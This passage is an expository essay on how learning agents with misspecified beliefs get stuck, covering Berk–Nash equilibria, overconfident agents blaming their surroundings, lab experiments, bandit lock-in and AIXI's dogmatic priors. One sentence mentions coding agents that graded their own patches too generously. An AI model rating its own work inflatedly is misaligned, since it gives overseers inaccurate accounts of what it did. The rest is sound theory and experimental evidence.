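The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every result its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the coin it is 0.20 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.93 for the 10% hypothesis. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis rises by the difference, 0.73, per toss on average, so the agent keeps growing more confident even though its predictions don't improve.

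### When actions produce the data

Berk's agent only watches, but if an agent's actions affect what it sees, the closest hypothesis depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the hypothesis it believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, defined the points at which action and belief are consistent. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief puts weight only on the hypotheses closest to the results of that action.

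The agent's behaviour can settle only at such a point, and it may not settle at all. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) points out that economists have constructed examples in which a misspecified agent's beliefs never converge.

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, the agent predicts the results of its chosen action perfectly and is wrong only about what other actions would produce. This is worse for the agent than the coin problem, because nothing in its record contradicts its predictions. In the coin problem, counting heads shows that 90% is wrong.

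### An overconfident agent that blames its surroundings

Heidhues and colleagues worked out how an agent can get into this position from a single false belief about itself. In one of their examples, someone who overrates his own ability decides how much of a job to delegate to a teammate. The team does worse than he expected, so he concludes that the teammate is less able than he thought and takes over more of the work. That lowers the team's output further, and he blames the teammate for this too.

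In the simplest version of their model, average output is

$$a + f - L(e - f),$$

where $a$ is the agent's ability, $f$ is an outside factor such as the teammate's ability, and $e$ is the agent's action. The best action is $e = f$, and $L$ is the loss from missing it. The agent sees its output, with some random noise, but never sees the loss separately. It updates its belief about $f$ by Bayes' rule and always takes the action that looks best. Its only fault is that it is certain of a value of $a$ that is too high.

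The arithmetic is simple if the loss is proportional to the size of the miss, $L(x) = k|x|$ with $k$ below 1. This is a limiting case, because the theorems require a loss without a sharp corner. Let the true values of $a$ and $f$ both be zero, let $k$ be 0.5, and suppose the agent is sure its ability is 10. It starts with the right belief about $f$, so it takes the right action, 0. It expects an output of 10 but gets 0 on average.

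The agent can explain the shortfall only by lowering its estimate of $f$. Lowering it by 1 reduces the output the agent would have expected by 1.5, of which 1 is direct and 0.5 arises because its action of 0 now looks too high. An estimate of −6.7 therefore explains the whole shortfall. But the agent then changes its action to −6.7, which lowers real output by a further 3.3 that it doesn't expect to lose. The table shows this process, assuming that the agent keeps each action long enough for the noise to average out.

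| | Belief about $f$ | Output it expects | Output it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 revision | −6.7 | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| After 2 | −11.1 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| After 3 | −14.1 | −4.1 | −7.0 |
| After 4 | −16.0 | −6.0 | −8.0 |
| In the limit | −20 | −10 | −10 |

The process stops when expected and actual output are equal. If the agent is too pessimistic by $d$, it expects $10 - d$ and gets $-kd$, and these are equal when

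$$d = \frac{10}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ the agent ends up too pessimistic by 20 and loses 10 in every period. Heidhues and colleagues call this learning *self-defeating* because the agent would have done better if it couldn't act on what it learned. If its action had stayed at 0, it would have stopped after one revision, too pessimistic by 6.7, and lost nothing.

An agent that is certain its ability is 10 below the true value has a much milder problem. It does better than it expected and concludes that $f$ is high. It raises its action to match, which lowers its output, and the disappointing result makes it reduce its estimate of $f$. It settles where $-10 + d = -kd$, so it overestimates $f$ by $d = 10/(1+k)$. With $k = 0.5$, it overestimates $f$ by 6.7 and loses 3.3 in output.

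| Agent | Error about $f$, $k=0.5$ | Loss per period | Error about $f$, $k=0.9$ | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 overconfident, free to act | 20 too low | 10 | 100 too low | 90 |
| 10 overconfident, action fixed at 0 | 6.7 too low | 0 | 5.3 too low | 0 |
| 10 underconfident, free to act | 6.7 too high | 3.3 | 5.3 too high | 4.7 |
| 10 underconfident, action fixed at 0 | 20 too high | 0 | 100 too high | 0 |

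Being able to choose its actions makes an overconfident agent's belief about $f$ less accurate and an underconfident agent's belief more accurate. Heidhues and colleagues prove for this form of output that an underconfident agent always loses less than the amount by which it underrates itself, whereas an overconfident agent can lose any multiple of the amount by which it overrates itself.

Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it more important to choose the right action, but the overconfident agent ends up five times further from that action. With a steeper loss, each wrong adjustment does more damage, and the agent has to become more pessimistic about $f$ to explain the damage.

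The steeper case also develops more slowly. With $k = 0.5$, each revision covers a third of the remaining distance to the final belief. With $k = 0.9$, it covers only a nineteenth, so the agent needs 13 revisions to get halfway. An auditor who checked the agent after one revision would find a smaller error than in the milder case (5.3 compared with 6.7).

In the general model, the agent's beliefs converge under some conditions on how output responds to ability, action and the outside factor. In the proof, an agent that overrates its ability must eventually rule out values of $f$ above the truth. That limits which actions it will take in the long run, which rules out further values of $f$, and the process repeats until only one value is left. Heidhues and colleagues show that if output is linear in $f$, an agent that plans ahead and is willing to give up some output for information converges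 to the same belief, because it becomes so sure of $f$ that it sees nothing left to learn.

### False assumptions that do no harm

Some false assumptions never affect the agent's choices. Suppose output is $(a+f)\,e - e^2/2$, where $a$ is the agent's ability, $f$ is its teammate's contribution and $e$ is the agent's effort. The best effort is then $a + f$. Both $a$ and $f$ are 10, but the agent is sure that $a$ is 20. Its output fits $a + f = 20$, so it concludes that its teammate contributes nothing and puts in an effort of 20. This is still the best effort, because its errors about $a$ and $f$ cancel.

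Heidhues and colleagues prove that an agent with a wrong belief about its ability is certain to end up acting well only if the best action depends on ability and the outside factor through a single combined quantity, as it does here. The data can't separate the two, which statisticians usually regard as a defect, but this protects the agent here because it never needs to separate them. So whether an assumption is true matters less to a designer than whether the best action depends on how the agent divides credit between the assumption and everything else. If the agent above also had to choose how much work to hand to its teammate, its error would badly hurt its performance.

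In another version of the model, the agent starts out unsure of both its ability $a$ and $f$, and it sees its output and a measure of its own contribution relative to everything else. If it unknowingly reads this measure 20 too high, it comes to believe its ability is 10 higher than it is. Its belief about $f$ then ends up as wrong as if it had been certain of its ability from the start. Any agent that grades its own work too generously, as the coding agents did when they reviewed their patches, could go wrong in the same way.

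### Do people learn this way?

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, recreated the model in a laboratory. They gave 171 men, mostly students, an IQ test and measured where each believed he ranked in his group. They invited only men because earlier studies had found men more overconfident. A week later, the participants played six rounds of a guessing game. In each round they had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10, and after an attempt they saw a score. The score rose with the hidden number and with the participant's true IQ rank, which nobody had told him. It fell by 0.48 for each unit by which the guess missed, before a common rescaling. This is almost the $k = 0.5$ case above, with IQ rank as ability and the hidden number as the outside factor.

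Participants had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each score, so they didn't need algebra and were free to conclude that their rank was lower than they had thought. In half the rounds, they got a fresh score after each guess. In the other half, later scores depended only on the first guess, so nothing they did afterwards could mislead them further. If the theory is right, overconfident people's guesses should keep falling in the rounds with fresh scores but not in the others.

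| Change in average error since the first guess | Second guess | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, fresh scores | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, first score only | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Underconfident, fresh scores | +2.8 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Underconfident, first score only | +3.5 | +3.1 | +3.2 |

The results follow the pattern the theory predicts. Between the second and fourth guesses, fresh scores moved overconfident people's guesses about 1.2 further down than they would otherwise have gone, which is 67% of the predicted amount. Underconfident people overshot and then came back, but only if they got fresh scores. The 13 men who judged their rank correctly stayed close to the true number.

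Most of the error arose at the first step, however. Overconfident people were 3.7 too low after a single score, and acting on that mistake added only 0.8. The total error was also about 40% smaller than the theory predicts. Götte and Kozakiewicz trace the difference to people revising their opinion of themselves, which the theory rules out. Over the experiment, the average overconfident participant went from overrating his rank by 29 percentile points to 17.

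Vanity made the problem worse but wasn't necessary for it. Another 155 men played the same game, but their score depended on another person's IQ rank. Those who overrated that person still went wrong, though less than those who had overrated themselves. Their fourth guess was on average 1.1 closer to the number, and 27% of them ended with an accurate view of the rank, compared with 18%. An agent with no self-esteem to protect can therefore have the same problem if its belief about one quantity is slow to change.

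The experiment may have steered people towards the error, because it described the task as guessing a number rather than working out their own rank. Götte and Kozakiewicz defend this framing as realistic. An investor, for instance, is trying to learn about the market and isn't thinking about his own skill.

Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary work. People took five short tests, and a computer gave them credit for only half of their correct answers. They were paid for each mark, and they knew that the computer missed some correct answers but not how many. After each test, they bid for the chance to take an extra test with accurate marking, and their bids revealed how many answers they thought they were getting right. Marray and colleagues divided the marks people had received by that number to work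 out what share of correct answers people believed earned credit.

Overconfident people thought the marker was harsher, as the theory predicts. But in the 2020 version of the paper, Marray and colleagues found no significant effect of repeated learning on this belief, and concluded that the difference had some other cause. In a later version, with 189 people recruited online, overconfident people's estimates were 44 percentage points below everyone else's after the first test and 42 points below after the fifth. A different statistical method in this version did show a small effect of learning, of one or two points per round.

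The large gap after the first test is weak evidence for the theory. The measure divides by the number of answers a person thinks he got right, so overconfidence lowers it almost by definition. Someone who got four answers right, received two marks and thinks he got six right will appear to believe that the marker credits a third of correct answers.

The small effect of later rounds is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory doesn't predict a much larger one in this setting. Suppose the same person gets discouraged, tries less hard, and gets 3.5 answers right on the next test while believing he got 5.5. He receives 1.75 marks on average, and his estimate falls from 33% to 32%. Effort would have to affect scores strongly for the vicious circle to show up in five rounds. Götte and Kozakiewicz's experiment is the better test of the mechanism, because they chose a scoring rule that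 heavily penalized wrong actions and varied whether people's guesses affected the feedback. Together the two studies suggest that people readily blame their surroundings for their own shortcomings, and that the further decline is real but modest unless mistakes are heavily penalized.

### Leaving a disappointing environment

In both experiments, people had to stay with the task. If an agent can leave, overconfidence may make it give up too soon. Suppose the earlier agent, which overestimates its ability by 10 and is certain of that estimate, has $k = 0.5$ and an alternative that pays −5. An accurate agent stays, because the task pays 0. The overconfident agent also stays at first, because it expects 10. By its fourth revision, its overconfidence has led it to expect only −6, so it leaves for the worse alternative.

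Heidhues and colleagues suggest that such an agent would move from one task that depends on ability to the next, blaming each in turn. Because it is certain of its ability, it learns nothing about itself from moving. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, consider an agent that starts with a mistaken opinion of its ability but can revise it. This agent can learn about its ability by moving, because its ability stays the same while its surroundings change.

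Suppose an agent's output is its ability plus the quality of its environment, where its true ability is 0 and environments average 0. The agent believes its ability is 10, with a standard deviation of 5, and knows that environments have a standard deviation of 10. Its first environment is average, so it produces 0. It divides the shortfall of 10 between ability and environment in proportion to their variances, so it lowers its estimate of its ability by 2, to 8, and rates the environment at -8. Staying longer wouldn't correct these beliefs, because they add up to the 0 it keeps producing. But it expects to produce 8 elsewhere, so it leaves. After four average environments it puts its ability at 5, and after sixteen at 2.

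An agent that believes its ability is −10 can instead get stuck in a poor environment. Suppose its first environment is poor and it produces −5, which is 5 more than it expected. It attributes 1 point of the difference to its ability and 4 to the environment, so it considers the environment unusually good and expects to produce −9 anywhere else. If it always goes where it expects the highest output, it never leaves, and it produces 5 less per period than it would in an average environment. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq conclude that overconfident agents change environments too readily but revise their opinion of themselves as they go, while underconfident agents can remain trapped in poor environments.

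This reverses the ranking in the model of Heidhues and colleagues, where underconfidence did less harm than overconfidence. A designer should worry more about overconfidence if the agent has to keep adjusting its actions within one environment, but underconfidence may do more damage if the agent can choose where to work.

The experiments offer some indirect support for the idea that new surroundings correct self-assessments, but they don't test the trap, because participants couldn't choose to stay or go. As Götte and Kozakiewicz note, the hidden number changed from round to round whether participants wanted it to or not. Under these forced changes, the average underconfident man went from underrating his rank by 20 percentile points to underrating it by 6. An underconfident agent left to itself might never seek out such changes.

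### Exposing the assumption by varying the action

The overconfident agent's own record gives it little reason to doubt its final belief. Heidhues and colleagues imagine the agent looking back over unlimited data and subtracting its predictions from its results to check whether the remaining noise has the distribution it should. The noise does have that distribution, because the agent has settled on one action and its model predicts correctly at that action.

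The model fails as soon as the action varies. With $k = 0.5$, the agent sits at −20, where it expects −10 and gets −10. At an action of −10 it would expect −15 and get −5. At an action of 0 it would expect −20 and get 0. It could still explain the results of any one of these actions by choosing a suitable value of $f$, but it would need a different value for each:

| Action | Average output | Value of $f$ that explains it |
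|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | −20 |
| −10 | −5 | −13.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −6.7 |

An auditor can look for this sign without knowing which assumption is false. If a quantity that is supposed to be constant appears to change whenever the agent acts differently, something else in the model is wrong. The auditor or designer has to make the agent vary its actions, because the agent believes that moving from −20 to −10 would lose it 5 per period, when it would actually gain 5.

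Another approach is to give the agent a rival model and let it switch if the rival does better. The usual measure is the *Bayes factor*, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the current model over all the data so far. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that switches when this ratio passes a fixed threshold.

Comparing models by their Bayes factor works well for the agent that allowed the coin only two possible biases. If a rival model gives heads a probability of two thirds, the Bayes factor in its favor grows by a factor of about 1.22 per toss on average, so it passes a threshold of 20 after about 15 tosses. The comparison fails for the overconfident agent, even if the rival model is correct. At an action of −20, both models predict an output of −10 with the same noise, so they give every result the same probability and the Bayes factor never changes.

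Ba's result gives the exact limit of this remedy. A false model can survive every possible rival if it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent's behaviour can settle into. In that equilibrium, the model's predictions are exactly right for the action taken, so a rival can get ahead only by chance. The probability that the Bayes factor in the rival's favour ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

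The condition that behaviour can settle there matters because our overconfident agent makes bad predictions on its way to −20, and a rival model might outperform its own before it arrives. The false model is most likely to survive if the agent starts close to the equilibrium or has a high threshold for switching. Comparing models is therefore most useful early, and later it is useful only with varied actions. Suppose an auditor makes the settled agent take an action of −10, where the false model predicts −15 and the correct one predicts −5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the agent's belief about $f$ stays at −20, about six trials would bring the Bayes factor to 20 on average.

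### Updating slowly on purpose

Both of these remedies rely on someone supplying a rival model or a varied action. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, propose a change to the updating rule itself, which can improve an agent's predictions even if nobody knows what is wrong with its hypotheses. After each observation the agent works out what Bayes' rule would have it believe, but moves only part of the way there:

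$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma_n)\times\text{old belief} + \gamma_n\times\text{Bayesian update}.$$

The weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as $1/n$. It must shrink fast enough for the noise to average out but not so fast that the agent effectively stops learning.

The earlier coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and the agent's two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 90% and 10%. Both are wrong, but a mixture of them can give the right probability. If the agent puts weight $w$ on the 90% hypothesis, it predicts heads with probability $0.9w + 0.1(1-w)$, which equals two thirds when $w = 17/24$, or about 0.71.

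Slow updating leads the agent to that weight. At 17/24, Bayes' rule would move its belief to 0.956 after a head and to 0.2125 after a tail. Heads come up twice as often, so the average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.956 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.2125 = 0.708 = \tfrac{17}{24},$$

and the belief has no tendency to move. From a belief of 0.9 the average update is 0.825, which pulls the agent down, and from 0.5 it is 0.633, which pulls it up.

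An ordinary Bayesian agent watching the same coin becomes certain of 90% because it makes each update in full. In log odds, a head always adds as much as a tail subtracts, and heads come up twice as often. The slow agent moves its probability only a small fraction of the way to the full update. Once it is fairly sure of 90%, a head hardly changes its belief while a tail changes it much more, so the rarer tails are enough to keep it from becoming certain.

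The example fits a theorem by Bervoets and colleagues. They assume that the agent has a finite set of hypotheses, that each hypothesis gives every result some chance, that the agent starts with some belief in each, and that the weights shrink at a suitable rate. The agent's predictions then converge to the mixture of its hypotheses closest to the truth, whereas Bayes' rule would find only the closest single hypothesis. The coin's chance of heads, two thirds, lies between 10% and 90%, so the closest mixture is exactly right. If the coin landed heads 95% of the time, no mixture could match that, and the slow agent would end up at 90% along with the Bayesian one.

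A mixture of hypotheses can also capture patterns that none of them contains. In one of their examples, an agent assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated, when diet actually affects sleep. Suppose one of its hypotheses says that 90% of people eat well and 90% sleep well, independently, and another says 10% and 10%. An even mixture predicts that half of people eat well, half sleep well, and 41% do both, whereas only 25% would do both if the two were independent. The agent can therefore predict the correlation correctly. But I wouldn't count on it to predict what happens if someone changes his diet, because predicting a correlation doesn't identify its cause.

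Slow updating is a disadvantage if the agent needs to know which hypothesis is true and not just what will happen next. Suppose a machine is either in state A or in state B, and a sensor reads "high" two thirds of the time in A and one third of the time in B. The agent wrongly believes that these figures are 90% and 10%. If the machine is in A, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of A despite its exaggerated view of the sensor, while the slow agent's probability for A never gets beyond 17/24. If the agent has instead confused the two states, so that it expects "high" only 10% of the time in A and 90% in B, the Bayesian becomes certain of B, while the slow agent still gives A a probability of 7/24. Bervoets and colleagues show that the slow agent ends up closer to the true state only when the Bayesian one fails to find it, so a designer who adopts the slow rule gains protection against those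 failures but loses accuracy whenever Bayes' rule would have been right.

The rule can also be extremely slow. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a Bayesian agent that starts from even odds is more than 99% sure once it has seen three more heads than tails. A rough calculation from the average movement suggests that with weights of $1/n$, the slow agent would typically need millions of tosses to be that sure. Weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$ also satisfy the theorem and would reduce this to something like a hundred, but the belief would be noisier along the way. A constant weight doesn't work as well because the belief never settles and oscillates around the right mixture, although a smaller weight makes the swings smaller.

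Other ways of being cautious don't have the same effect. Some statisticians recommend raising each likelihood to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule, so that every observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the agent watching the coin would need 300 tosses to reach the odds it otherwise reached in 30, but it would still become wrongly certain of 90%.

Slow updating can also help detect when all of an agent's hypotheses are false. If one were true, and no two were identical, the agent's belief should end up entirely on the true one, so a belief that stays divided after a great deal of data is a sign that none is. Bervoets and colleagues leave it to future work to decide how much data and how much division should count as a warning, which is difficult because the rule updates slowly.

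For a coin, it is easier to count the heads. Bervoets and colleagues acknowledge that simple frequencies would give the right answer in their setting, but recommend their rule because it also applies where an agent has too few repetitions to count. Their theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, so it offers no guarantee for the overconfident agent at −20, whose own actions produce the data that mislead it. That agent still needs someone to make it act differently or doubt its ability.

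## Why agents that always take the best-looking option get stuck

The overconfident agent went wrong because it was certain of something false. An agent with no false assumptions can also get stuck if it always chooses whatever looks best and has bad luck early on.

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, and a greedy agent tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A fails and B succeeds. The agent then never goes back to A, because A's average stays at 0 while B's one success keeps its average above 0, even if B fails often later. The agent averages 0.1 fewer successes per round than it would by choosing A. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least 0.02 successes per round, and it doesn't shrink with time.

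Like the pessimistic agent that declined tasks it could have done, this agent never gets the evidence that would correct its low estimate of A.

### Why a longer trial period is only a partial fix

An agent can still get stuck on B after trying each option ten times. A only has to finish its trial with an average so low that B's average never drops below it afterwards. This is more likely than A failing all ten times, which has a chance of only about 1 in 10,000.

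A has a 5.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten tries. The chance that B's average never falls below one third, however long the agent goes on, is 38%. To see why, score each of B's successes as +2 and each failure as −1, so that its average is below one third exactly when the total is negative. Let $r$ be the chance that the total ever drops one point below its starting value. The next result either takes it down at once or lifts it by two, leaving three points to lose, so

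$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 r^3,$$

and the relevant solution is $r = 0.618$. Multiplying 5.5% by 38% gives a 2.1% chance that the agent abandons A for good, about 200 times the chance of ten straight failures.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) turns this argument into a general theorem. In its model, each customer reads all the earlier reviews and buys whichever of two products looks better, so together the customers act like one greedy agent making many choices. If each option starts with $N$ tries and the gap between the options is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$, the chance that nobody ever chooses the better one again is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$. In that range, a hundred times as much initial data may reduce the risk only tenfold. This lower bound starts to fall quickly once $N$ is well above one over the squared gap, which is 100 tries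 for a gap of 0.1. A long enough initial trial therefore works, but a designer would need to know the gap to choose its length.

### A Bayesian agent that never explores

An agent can get stuck even when its prior is correct. Suppose the average rewards of two options are drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule and always chooses the option with the higher expected reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent never tries the option that initially looks worse is at least the initial gap between the two expected rewards.

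The proof tracks $Z_t$, the amount by which the agent expects the favourite to beat the rival, given everything it has seen before round $t$. This amount starts at the initial gap, $\Delta$, and the agent tries the rival only if $Z_t$ falls to zero or below.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. This makes $Z_t$ a *martingale*, so its average over all possible runs is $\Delta$ in every round. Let $\tau$ be the round in which the agent first chooses the rival, or the last round if it never does. The average of $Z_\tau$ is also $\Delta$ by the *optional stopping theorem*, which applies because whether to stop depends only on what has already happened and there is a fixed last round. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game can't expect to profit by choosing when to leave.

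In runs where the agent gets to the rival, $Z_\tau$ is at most 0. In all other runs it is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$\Delta = E[Z_\tau] \le 0 \times P(\text{rival tried}) + 1 \times P(\text{rival never tried}),$$

which means that the chance of never trying the rival is at least $\Delta$. With expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, it is at least 10%.

The true figure can be far higher. Suppose the favourite's average reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and the rival's 0.1 or 0.9. The agent's estimate for the favourite always stays above 0.5, the rival's expected reward, so it never tries the rival. Half the time the rival's average is 0.9, and the agent then loses 0.3 per round on average. It would have learned which case it was in by trying the rival a few times.

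Avoiding the rival does harm only if the rival is better. When the two options' rewards are independent, the favourite's results give no information about the rival, so an untried rival is as likely to be excellent as it was at the start. Banihashem and colleagues use this to show that expected regret grows in proportion to time for a wide range of priors, though the guaranteed rate can be tiny. If the favourite's average is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 and the rival's anywhere from 0 to 1, their formula guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.00002 per round.

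### Confidence ranges of fixed width

A natural remedy is to give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt. After $n$ tries with an average of $m$, an agent could consider a range of values,

$$m \pm \sqrt{\eta/n},$$

where $\eta$ (eta) sets the width. With $\eta = 2$, the range has at least a 96% chance of containing the true average after any given number of tries. An optimist judges each option by the top of its range, a greedy agent by the middle, and a pessimist by the bottom.

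This isn't enough if $\eta$ stays fixed. Banihashem and colleagues prove that an agent that judges options by any numbers inside such ranges has at least an $e^{-O(\eta)}$ chance of never choosing the better option after the initial data. Here $O(\eta)$ means at most a constant times $\eta$. The result assumes that success rates aren't close to 0 or 1, that there are enough initial data to keep the ranges narrower than the whole scale, and that the gap between the options is small relative to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Regret is then at least the product of the gap, this probability and the number of rounds.

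The width of an option's range depends only on how often the agent has tried that option, so the range doesn't widen while the agent ignores it. Suppose an optimist with $\eta = 1$ has seen option A succeed 7 times in 25 tries. The top of A's range is 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48. B's true rate is 50%, so the top of its range will probably stay above 0.48 forever, in which case the agent won't return to A. A has about a 1 in 800 chance of starting this badly. With $\eta = 2$, A would have to succeed 5 times or fewer in those 25 tries for the agent to get stuck, and the chance of that is about 1 in 19,000. Widening the range therefore reduces the risk sharply but doesn't remove it.

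Banihashem and colleagues show that an optimistic agent's risk of failure does fall exponentially with $\eta$, so their lower bound has the right form. To keep regret from growing in proportion to time, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in some standard exploration rules. Pessimism doesn't help, since the lower bound on a pessimistic agent's risk is at least roughly as high as a greedy agent's, however pessimistic the agent is. In simulations of two options with success rates of 55% and 45% or 51% and 49%, with 1,000 runs per setting, failures became more common as optimism decreased.

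A few optimists can protect everyone else, because all customers read the same reviews. If a random 10% of customers are optimists, the loss incurred while learning rises by up to ten times, but the long-run risk depends on the optimists' $\eta$ and hardly at all on how the others behave. This suggests that a single agent could be optimistic in only a tenth of its rounds and still get most of the protection.

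### When a greedy agent succeeds

Greedy agents do well on some problems, usually because the results from one option also carry information about others. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this information is enough for a greedy agent to succeed. They assume that the agent knows a finite list of possible reward patterns, one of which is true, and always acts on the pattern that best fits its data.

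Suppose A actually succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and the agent considers one other pattern. The table shows two versions of this problem.

| Other pattern the agent considers | What B's results reveal | Outcome after an early failure of A |
|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 50% | Nothing, since B succeeds 50% of the time either way | Stuck on B |
| A 30%, B 40% | The truth, since B succeeds 50% of the time and not 40% | Returns to A |

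In both versions, the agent tries each option once. If A fails, which has a 40% chance, the false pattern tends to fit better and the agent switches to B. In the top row, it then stays with B forever. In the bottom row, B's results eventually rule out the false pattern, so the agent recovers without deliberately exploring.

Slivkins and colleagues call the false pattern in the top row a *decoy*. The best option under the decoy is inferior in reality, but its reward is the same in both. A problem without decoys is *self-identifiable*, meaning that knowing the true value of any inferior option is enough to show that it's inferior. For example, if the agent knows that two success rates add up to 100% and learns that one of them is 40%, it knows to choose the other.

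They prove that a greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically if the problem is self-identifiable, whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy, and the agent starts with one try of each option, it has a positive chance of choosing the decoy's option forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to time. That chance may be very small, since its guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or the differences between patterns get smaller.

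Success on a self-identifiable problem is little evidence that the agent's method is good. Slivkins and colleagues point out that almost any method would succeed there, as long as it stops choosing an option once it is confident of the option's value and knows the option is inferior.

Most of the structures that researchers commonly study have decoys. Suppose a shop chooses one of two headlines and one of two pictures for an advertisement, and their effects on sales add up. The better headline raises sales by 5 and the worse one lowers them by 5. The better picture raises sales by 2 and the worse one lowers them by 2. The best advertisement therefore gains 7, and the better headline with the worse picture gains 3. Now suppose the shop thinks that the better headline raises sales by only 2 and that the worse picture raises them by 1. It believes this combination is the best available and expects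 it to gain 3. The shop runs that advertisement and sees the gain it expected.

Slivkins and colleagues found that almost all problems of this additive kind have decoys. They found the same for problems where the agent knows only that similar options have similar rewards, or that reward is a polynomial function of a single number such as a price.

A designer can check a real system for a decoy by asking whether, in any situation the agent considers possible, its current choice would be best and would produce the results it now sees. If so, and the choice is in fact inferior, the agent's own results will never show it. The same is true of the self-confirming equilibria in the previous section, but here the agent's hypotheses include the truth.

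### When varied circumstances replace exploration

A greedy agent can learn from changing circumstances what it would otherwise have to explore to find out. Suppose a driver chooses among several roads each morning and must learn how distance and traffic affect her travel time. If distance and traffic vary independently on every road, she will see enough combinations to learn both effects, whichever roads she prefers. She then knows how long the other roads would have taken. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy agent succeeds in problems like this, where the effects add together, if every option's features vary in all directions. Even small variations are enough in the long run.

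But suppose there is also a ferry, whose travel time doesn't depend on distance or traffic. A driver who wrongly thinks the ferry is slow can learn everything about roads and still never take it. Variation also doesn't help if the agent knows only that similar situations have similar results, because it can infer little from one situation about very different ones.

A greedy agent can also do well when it has very many options and many of them are nearly as good as the best, because wrongly rejecting a good option then matters less. Banihashem and colleagues cite such results for problems in which the number of options is much larger than the square root of the number of rounds.

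### Why an optimal agent may also stop on the wrong option

Planning ahead reduces the risk of getting stuck but doesn't always remove it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who experiments with prices to learn how customers respond. Even a seller who follows the best possible long-term plan may settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake.

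Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that pays 0.5 in every round and a new option that succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time. The agent considers these two rates equally likely at first. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The best plan is to keep trying the new option until its failures outnumber its successes by a certain margin, then switch to the safe option. The right margin depends on how much the agent values future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as one now.

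If the new option's true success rate is 70%, the chance that its failures ever outnumber its successes by $k$ is $(3/7)^k$. The table gives the result for a greedy agent (which tries the new option when the two look equal) and for optimal agents with increasing patience.

| Agent | Gives up when failures lead by | Chance of abandoning a better option |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 43% |
| Optimal, discount factor 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
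| Optimal, discount factor 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Optimal, discount factor 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

Once the agent gives up on an option, it never tries it again. This is lock-in, but it isn't premature convergence, because another trial would lose more on average than it would gain. An auditor who finds an agent stuck on the wrong option therefore can't conclude that the agent reasoned badly.

Another trial may be worth more to the designer than to the agent. If a thousand copies of the agent will reuse what one copy learns, that copy should explore far more than its own task would justify.

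### Beliefs about catastrophe

An agent that plans ahead and discounts the future only slightly can still refuse to explore if it thinks exploring would be disastrous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe this problem can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI plans optimally and updates by Bayes' rule. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, so it never rules out the true environment if that environment is computable.

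Leike and Hutter start with any fixed way of behaving, called a policy. They describe an environment that works normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. They then give AIXI a *dogmatic prior*, which makes this punishing environment much more probable than the normal mixture of possibilities, with odds of 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

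While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict exactly the same results, so the odds never change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent deviates, it expects at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure of punishment and would stay with an option that gives a reward of 0.02 per round, even if another would give 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any option whose expected reward isn't zero.

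The same kind of bias does much less harm to an agent that only predicts. If a computer could generate the sequence and it is deterministic, changing the starting assumptions adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees what happens next whatever it believes. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids.

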